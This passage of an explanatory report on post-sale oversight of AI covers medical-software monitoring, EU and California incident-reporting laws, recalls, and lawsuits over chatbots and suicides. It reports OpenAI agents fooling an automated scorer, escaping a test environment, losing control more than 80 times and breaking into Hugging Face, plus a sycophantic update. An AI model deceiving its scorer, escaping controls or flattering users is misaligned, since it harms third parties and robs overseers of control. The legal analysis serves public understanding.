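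FDA's *Methods and Tools for Effective Postmarket Monitoring* describes research intended to catch this. One project detects images unlike those the software learned from. Another watches for changes in accuracy over time, and a third compares performance across hospitals without moving patients' records to a central database. All three could have helped with the new scanner. But they are research projects, and the page does not require manufacturers or hospitals to use the results.

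The FDA has asked the public how to monitor these devices and received more than 100 comments, according to MedTech Dive. Hospitals said manufacturers should do the monitoring, since many hospitals, especially rural ones, lack the staff. Manufacturers opposed new rules that would apply to every device and preferred to rely on existing quality requirements. One of their associations argued that "locked" models, which don't change by themselves, may need no monitoring after sale. But the brain-scan software shows that a locked model can become less accurate when the scanner or the patients change, so it still needs monitoring.

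Monitoring requires both the manufacturer, which understands the software, and the hospital, which knows which patients turned out to have a bleed. A workable rule would make the manufacturer responsible for the analysis and require hospitals to supply a sample of outcomes, with help for those that can't afford it.

Andrea Downing, who runs a patients' rights group, wrote that a device's errors can lead to extra visits, extra tests and confusion about why a care plan changed. Ordinary injury reports rarely include these harms, and better statistics on accuracy wouldn't solve the problem.

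An AI system that reads medical scans is far easier to monitor than a chatbot, because a later scan or an operation often shows whether its reading was right.

### What developers have to report

The European Union and California both have laws that require AI developers to report some incidents. In December 2026 they compare as follows:

| | EU: high-risk systems | EU: most powerful general-purpose models | California: frontier models |
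|---|---|---|---|
| In force? | Postponed to December 2027 or August 2028 | Since August 2025 | Since January 2026 |
| What triggers a report | A serious incident | A serious incident | A "critical safety incident" |
| Deadline | 2 to 15 days | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the voluntary code | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Who receives it | National regulators | The EU's AI Office, and national regulators where appropriate | The state's Office of Emergency Services |

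The EU's AI Act defines a serious incident as one that leads, even indirectly, to any of these:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health;
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, such as a power grid;
- a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

The EU AI Act's strictest reporting rules cover "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants. Under Article 73, providers would have two days to report an infrastructure disruption, ten for a death and 15 for most other incidents. These duties were to begin in August 2026, but the EU postponed the high-risk rules until December 2, 2027 for most such systems and August 2, 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices.

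The duties for general-purpose models with systemic risk were not postponed, and since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine companies that ignore them. The law doesn't set reporting deadlines in days, but the code of practice gives companies that signed it two days to report an infrastructure disruption, five for a serious cybersecurity breach (including theft of a model's weights), ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. These deadlines run from when the company learns that its model was involved. The company must then send updates at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code in 2025, while Meta refused.

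California's law, SB 53, is much narrower. A critical safety incident must fit one of four descriptions:

- someone steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, and this results in death or injury;
- a "catastrophic risk" becomes real, which means that a single event of certain kinds kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage;
- a developer loses control of a model, causing death or injury;
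- a model deceives its developer to escape controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

The last of these is the most innovative because it can apply before anyone is hurt and a model is released. It might cover some of what OpenAI's agents did in July 2026, depending on whether fooling an automated scorer counts as subverting the developer's controls.

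If a company that signed the EU code learned that its chatbot had contributed to a user's suicide, it would have ten days to tell the AI Office. California's SB 53 would normally not require the company to report the same death, because no one had stolen the model's weights or lost control of the model. The families suing OpenAI may therefore learn more through the courts than California learns through SB 53.

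A narrow law has advantages. In a report requested by California's governor, Bommasani and colleagues recommended starting with a tightly defined set of harms, because trivial reports had sometimes overwhelmed reporting systems in other industries. They also wanted developers to be required to report and users to be able to report voluntarily. SB 53 also lets members of the public report critical safety incidents. But the researchers noted that compliance can be poor even where reporting is mandatory, as with reactions to vaccines.

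Neither California's nor the EU's incident reporting system had given the public much information by early December. California's Office of Emergency Services must publish an anonymised summary every year, starting on January 1, 2027, but the individual reports are exempt from the state's public records law. The EU has no equivalent requirement to publish the incident reports its AI Office receives. Official figures from both were hard to find, so journalists and researchers still depend on lawsuits, companies' own disclosures and the incident databases.

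A larger gap would remain even if every company complied perfectly, because both laws require a report only after someone has connected the harm to a model. For most of the time that Vioxx was on sale, the doctors treating its victims did not connect the heart attacks to the drug, so a law requiring them to report every heart attack caused by Vioxx would have produced very few reports.

A regulator has to ask for comparisons as well as incident reports to find harms of that kind. After 2002 the FDA made Merck monitor heart risks in all its Vioxx trials and submit the results, and one of those trials confirmed that the drug increased those risks. A regulator could likewise require the developer of a popular chatbot to release major updates to a random group of users first, measure agreed signs of distress and dependence in both groups, and publish the difference.

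## Recalls and liability for defective products

Companies can sell most household products in the United States without government approval. Cribs, bicycle helmets and some other goods must meet federal standards, but officials usually don't review a design before it goes on sale. Most legal controls apply after sale. Companies must report dangerous defects and fix or refund the products, and people injured by a product can sue for compensation. The European Union also imposes a general duty to sell only safe products, but most products can still go on sale there without approval.

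### The Peloton recall

The Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) is the federal agency responsible for most household goods. A company must contact the CPSC within 24 hours of getting information that reasonably suggests a product has a defect that could create a substantial hazard, or poses an unreasonable risk of serious injury or death. If the evidence is unclear, the company may take ten working days to investigate.

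In December 2018 Peloton, an American maker of exercise equipment, began receiving reports that its Tread+ treadmill had pulled people, pets or objects under its back end. It did not tell the CPSC until March 2021. By then it had received more than 150 reports, and a child had died.

After a report like this, CPSC staff study the incidents and may test the product. They consider how many units have the defect, how likely it is to hurt someone and how severe the injury could be. If the hazard is serious, they negotiate a repair, replacement or refund with the company. A company that stops sales and starts a recall within 20 working days can avoid a formal finding about the defect.

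Peloton resisted a recall at first. On April 17 the CPSC warned families with small children or pets to stop using the treadmill, and Peloton called the warning "inaccurate and misleading". On May 5 it agreed to recall about 125,000 machines. Owners could get a full refund or have Peloton move the treadmill to a room that children couldn't enter. Peloton also sent out software that locked the machine after each use. If it had kept refusing, the CPSC would have had to force a recall by winning a formal hearing, which can take years. In 2023 Peloton paid a penalty of about $19 million, mostly for reporting the defect too late.

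This system's advantage is that nobody had to predict the hazard. A reviewer approving treadmills before sale might never have thought to test what happens to a toddler behind one. But the first warning came from the company with the most to lose, and it came more than two years late.

The Consumer Product Safety Commission's powers probably do not cover chatbots, because the law defines a consumer product as an "article" and a chatbot usually runs on the developer's computers. A developer that learns its chatbot is reinforcing users' delusions therefore has no clear federal duty to report it within 24 hours.

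### Recalling a model

A treadmill recall depends on owners doing something, and most owners of recalled products do nothing. CPSC staff estimated in 2017 that companies had corrected only about 6% of the recalled products already in consumers' hands. AI models range from much easier to recall than a treadmill to impossible:

| Product | What the maker can do | Who may keep the dangerous version |
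|---|---|---|
| Treadmill | Offer a refund or repair | Owners who miss or ignore the recall |
| Chatbot on the developer's computers | Change or withdraw the model | Nobody |
| Another company's app that uses the hosted model | Withdraw the old version | Nobody, though the app may stop working properly |
| Downloaded weights | Publish a better version and ask people to switch | Anyone with a copy |

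OpenAI took about a day to reverse an April 2025 update that had made its model too flattering, and users didn't have to do anything. But this also means that someone the update harmed might never learn that the model was at fault. A recall rule for hosted models should therefore require the developer to notify users and keep a copy of the withdrawn version, so that courts and researchers can test it later.

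Users may also object to losing a model, whereas few treadmill owners would object to a recall. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, so many people complained that the company restored the old model for paying customers within days.

A developer can also cut off a single user. In April 2026 a woman told a California court that her ex-boyfriend would use ChatGPT to plan violence against her. OpenAI had already suspended his account, and a judge ordered the company to keep it locked until a hearing in May, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*. No court could enforce a similar order against someone running a downloaded model on his own computer.

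Suppose 10,000 people have downloaded a model's weights and 100 of them use it for fraud. If 95% of them delete their copies after a recall, 500 people still have one, and those 500 probably include nearly all the fraudsters. The recall would work better against accidents, since a hospital or software company has good reason to replace a model that might harm its patients or customers.

Since August 2026, the EU's AI Act has let the European Commission order the developer of a general-purpose model to restrict, withdraw or recall it. For a downloadable model, such an order could at least stop the developer from distributing more copies.

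### What counts as a defect

A recall protects future users, whereas product liability compensates people whom the product has already injured. American courts generally recognise three kinds of defect:

- A product has a manufacturing defect if it departs from its intended design, like one treadmill that leaves the factory with a cracked bolt.
- It has a design defect if the maker could have avoided a foreseeable danger by adopting a reasonable alternative design. Every unit then has the same fault.
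- It has a warning defect if the maker left out reasonable instructions or warnings about a foreseeable danger.

Manufacturing defects should be rare in chatbots because every copy of a model is identical, though a server running a damaged copy of the weights would have one. A harder case is a model trained to refuse dangerous requests that answers one in a million of them anyway. The injured person could argue that the answer departed from the intended design, which would help in court because a manufacturing claim succeeds even if the company took every possible care. But the same weights produced the refusals, so the failure rate looks more like a feature of the design.

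In California, someone claiming a design defect can argue that the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, or show that the design caused the injury. In the second case, the company must then prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. Someone suing over a chatbot might argue that it should have been designed to end any conversation in which a user mentions suicide. The company could reply that this would leave people alone when they most need help, and that a model that keeps talking and suggests a helpline is safer. A jury would need evidence about how users fare under each design, and little exists.

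In a warning claim, a notice that a chatbot "can make mistakes" probably isn't enough if the danger is emotional dependence. The claimant must also show that a better warning would have made a difference.

### The Garcia ruling

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024. He had spent ten months using Character.AI, an app whose chatbots play fictional characters, celebrities and professionals such as therapists. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the app's maker, Character Technologies, along with its two founders and Google.

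In *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc.*, the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida ruled on May 21, 2025 only on whether the lawsuit could continue. At that stage a judge has to treat the plaintiff's factual allegations as true, so the court did not find that the app was defective or that it caused Sewell's death.

The defendants argued that the app was a service, to which product liability doesn't apply. Courts have usually refused to treat words and ideas as products, including those in violent video games. Garcia's complaint covered both what the chatbots wrote and how the company designed the app. She alleged that it didn't check users' ages, gave them no way to report problems or block indecent content, and had its characters imitate human habits such as saying "Uhm". The judge accepted that the app was a product for claims about its design, but not for claims about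 the ideas it expressed.

The judge also let Garcia argue that the company had a duty to reduce a foreseeable risk it could control, and that it had failed to warn parents. Garcia said she would have kept her son off the app if she had known the dangers. The judge rejected a claim that the defendants had intentionally inflicted emotional distress.

The defendants argued that the First Amendment protects users' right to receive a chatbot's output, as it protects players of video games. The judge agreed that Character Technologies could defend its users' rights, but said it had not explained why "words strung together by an LLM" (large language model) are speech. At this stage, she was "not prepared to hold" that they are, so the company could raise the argument again later.

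FIRE's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, a case summary by a free-speech group, calls the judge's First Amendment analysis "cursory" and points out that courts have rejected similar claims against other media for decades. This is a serious objection to some of the claims. An age check doesn't restrict anyone's ideas, so a court can require one without judging what a chatbot wrote. Flattery is harder to classify, because the developer chooses it in training but it reaches the user only as words. A rule against a flattering design would change what the chatbot tells people.

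No higher court will rule on these points in Garcia's case, because the companies agreed in January 2026 to settle it. The court dismissed the lawsuit and gave the parties 90 days to finalise the agreement or reopen the case (JURIST, *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide*, 2026). The companies also agreed to settle suits by families in Colorado, New York and Texas, on terms that the court documents don't disclose (Jamaica Gleaner, *Google and chatbot maker Character to settle lawsuit*, 2026). The ruling was one trial judge's preliminary decision, which other courts don't have to follow, so the law firm Morrison Foerster overstated it by titling its analysis *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law*.

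### Raine and the other cases against OpenAI

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, died by suicide in April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI that August, alleging that ChatGPT had told him his suicidal thoughts were valid and had given him information about methods.

OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused Adam Raine's death. In its answer to the lawsuit, the company says the chat history shows ChatGPT directing him to crisis services and trusted people more than 100 times, according to MLex's *OpenAI answers US chatbot safety complaint from family of Adam Raine* (2025). It also says he told ChatGPT that he had repeatedly reached out to people around him. PC Gamer's *OpenAI says teen's misuse of ChatGPT is to blame for his suicide* quotes the company blaming his "misuse" and "unforeseeable use" of the product, because its terms forbid using ChatGPT for suicide or self-harm.

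The causation defence is stronger than the claim that the use was unforeseeable, which is weak because a company that forbids a particular use has evidently foreseen it. A hundred referrals to help are relevant evidence on causation, but they don't excuse a harmful answer given between them, and a jury would need to read the conversations. The user's conduct can still reduce the damages owed. Under California's rules, if a jury set the damages at $10 million and found the user 30% responsible, the company would owe $7 million.

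Raine's case is now part of the "ChatGPT Product Liability Cases", a proceeding in which a judge joined 12 lawsuits from several counties in February 2026. San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re* (2026) records that OpenAI supported the move and Raine's father opposed it. The order left each family's claim separate but lets one judge handle shared questions about evidence and law. The lawyers who asked for coordination said their cases involved the same version of ChatGPT. They allege that OpenAI designed it to create dependence, with a memory for intimate details, human-like mannerisms and heightened flattery.

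By December 1 the proceeding had grown to 33 cases before Judge Ethan Schulman, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). Most include claims of strict product liability, negligence and wrongful death. OpenAI argues, as Character Technologies did, that its chatbot is a service. If it won that argument, the families could probably still sue for negligence, but they would have to prove that OpenAI was careless. OpenAI has asked the public to reserve judgment, saying that initial filings often leave out important circumstances.

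Some cases concern victims who never used the chatbot. Suzanne Adams's son killed her and then himself, and her estate is suing OpenAI. The suits over the deaths allege that ChatGPT had confirmed his belief that she was spying on him. One was among the 12 that the judge coordinated, and a second continues in federal court, according to The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*. In a case over a 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI says it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone (Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). The defence of user misconduct works differently in these cases because a victim who never used the app did not misuse it or accept its terms. The company can instead argue that the killer's decision caused the deaths.

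### The EU's new rules on defective products

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive counts software as a product, whether it runs on the customer's device or on the company's computers, so European courts won't have to decide whether it is a product or a service. The directive doesn't count information as a product, so courts may still have to separate a chatbot's design from the content of its answers. These rules take effect on December 9, 2026, and cover products that companies put on the market after that date.

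People can claim for death, injury, damaged property and lost personal data. Injury includes medically recognised psychological harm, which matters for chatbots. A company can't avoid this liability through its terms of use.

The new directive also deals with products that change after sale. Suppose a chatbot is safe in January, an update in June makes it encourage delusions, and a user becomes ill in July. Under the 1985 directive, the developer could argue that the defect didn't exist when the product went on sale. Under the new directive, it can't use that defence if it controlled the update. It can also be liable for failing to provide an update needed for safety. A company that substantially modifies someone else's model, perhaps by retraining it, can become liable as a manufacturer.

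Claims also become easier to prove. A claimant with a plausible case can ask the court to order the company to disclose relevant evidence, such as test results. If the company refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant need only show that the product was likely defective or that the defect likely caused the injury. The court then presumes that point, and the company can try to disprove it.

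A company can still escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect given the scientific and technical knowledge of the time, though EU countries may remove this defence for some products. Failing to test for a defect is no excuse if it could have been discovered. OpenAI would have struggled to use this defence for its flattering update, because researchers already knew about sycophancy. The defect must also have been undiscoverable for as long as the company controlled the product, so a developer that can still update its chatbot can't rely on what scientists knew at launch if they have learned more since.

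### Losses that lawsuits don't reach

Even generous liability rules leave some harm uncompensated. If a chatbot's bad tax advice costs two million people $40 each, the total is $80 million, but hardly anyone will hire a lawyer over $40. A class action can combine small claims, but many online services make customers agree to individual arbitration instead.

State governments can sue on the public's behalf. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, accusing it of negligence, deceptive practices and selling a defective product, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). Bernard and Hendrix (2026) report in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that eight more states filed separate but coordinated suits in October, with many accusations similar to earlier ones against Meta.

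Liability is harder to assign when the cause of an injury is unclear. If a painkiller adds 2,000 heart attacks to 10,000 that would have happened anyway, the chance that it caused any particular patient's heart attack is about 17%. Civil courts usually require a claimant to show that the product more likely than not caused the injury. If statistics were the only evidence, every patient would lose and the maker would pay nothing for the 2,000 heart attacks its drug caused. If the drug caused 11,000 extra heart attacks, the chance would rise to 52% and all 21,000 patients could win, including the 10,000 whom the drug had not harmed.

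If a chatbot raised its users' risk of suicide by 5%, it would be responsible for about one in 21 suicides among them. Conversation records can give much stronger evidence that it contributed to a particular death than this average does, but they are least useful when the influence was gradual.

Several companies may also share responsibility. Google argued that it had neither made nor distributed Character.AI. Garcia alleged that the underlying model began at Google, that Google supplied essential computing power, and that it later paid $2.7 billion for a licence and rehired the founders. The judge let the claim that Google was a component manufacturer proceed. A component manufacturer can be liable if its part was defective, or if it played a substantial role in integrating the part into a product and that integration made the product defective.

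A developer that sells the same model to thousands of app makers may have no role in designing any of their apps. If an app's design caused the harm and its maker has no money, the victim may get nothing. The EU's Product Liability Directive helps by letting a victim recover the full amount from any liable company, but a developer whose model wasn't defective may not be liable.

Courts also limit who can recover losses after an accident. In the 1960s, foot-and-mouth virus infected cattle near a British research institute, officials closed local livestock markets, and auctioneers sued the institute for their lost business. The judge assumed that the virus had escaped through carelessness but still ruled against the auctioneers, because the institute owed a duty to cattle owners, not to everyone who made money from selling cattle. American and English courts remain reluctant to compensate purely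 financial losses that spread from an accident, and a cyberattack by an AI agent could cause many such losses.

The largest disasters would cause more damage than any company could pay for. Suppose a developer is worth $50 billion and has a one in 1,000 chance each year of causing $5 trillion in damage. The expected damage is $5 billion a year, but the company can't lose more than it has, so its own expected loss is only $50 million a year. A safety measure that removed the danger for $1 billion a year would be well worth it for the public, but it would cost shareholders far more than it saved them.

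Compulsory insurance would narrow that gap. Operators of American nuclear plants must carry insurance and pay into a shared fund after a serious accident, which together provide about $16 billion. That would still cover only 0.3% of a $5 trillion loss, and compensation can't help the people who died.

Suing before a disaster is also difficult, and Law360's *Sue To Stop AI Armageddon?* reports that lawyers doubt it would work. Courts usually require a claimant to show an injury or a specific, imminent threat of one. A small chance of catastrophe for everyone does not meet that requirement.

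### California's suit over a test

California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI on November 16, 2026, over the July attack on Hugging Face. Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them, according to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026).

The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* from the California Attorney General's Office alleges that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI knew the models were dangerous but tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight. It also alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and obstructed the state's investigation. According to the complaint, OpenAI has admitted to the office that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

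No court has ruled on these allegations. OpenAI told Boone that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. It says it has published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards since July. The company doesn't dispute that its agents escaped and broke into Hugging Face, so the argument will mainly be about whether it took reasonable care and told the public the truth.

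Product liability law would fit these facts badly, and California isn't suing under it. OpenAI had not sold the model, Hugging Face was not injured as a consumer, and a test is not a product. The EU directive wouldn't help Hugging Face either, since only individuals can claim under it. Hugging Face could sue for negligence, as anyone can when someone's carelessness damages their property, but that would compensate only Hugging Face, and only for this attack.

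The state relies instead on two broader laws. One forbids unfair or deceptive business practices and allows penalties of up to $2,500 per violation. The maximum total would be $200,000 if the court counted each of the 80 losses of control as a violation, or $2.5 billion if it counted a million misled customers. This claim doesn't require anyone to have bought the model under test, but it depends partly on what OpenAI promised, because a developer that promised nothing about its testing would be harder to accuse of deception.

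The other law concerns public nuisances, meaning activities that unreasonably interfere with rights the whole public shares. California used it against former makers of lead paint, who agreed in 2019 to pay $305 million towards removing hazards from homes. Courts elsewhere have been less willing to apply public nuisance law so broadly. In 2021 Oklahoma's supreme court refused to apply it to a company that sold opioid painkillers. OpenAI can argue that an attack on one company isn't an injury to the public. Bonta answers that further tests could endanger any computer connected to the internet.

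A court could also apply the rule for abnormally dangerous activities, such as blasting with explosives, under which the person responsible pays for the damage even after taking every precaution. But that rule is meant for dangers that reasonable care can't remove. If basic isolation would have stopped OpenAI's agents, as many security experts think, negligence is the better claim. Congress could avoid the question by passing the draft SAFE AI Act, which would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties.

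A developer can therefore be held liable for harm from a test, though probably not under product liability law. The most useful remedy in California's suit may be a court order rather than money. A judge could require OpenAI to isolate and monitor its models before it runs another dangerous test, which is close to what the Select Agent Program requires of a virology laboratory. But the order would bind only OpenAI, and only after an attack had given the state grounds to sue.
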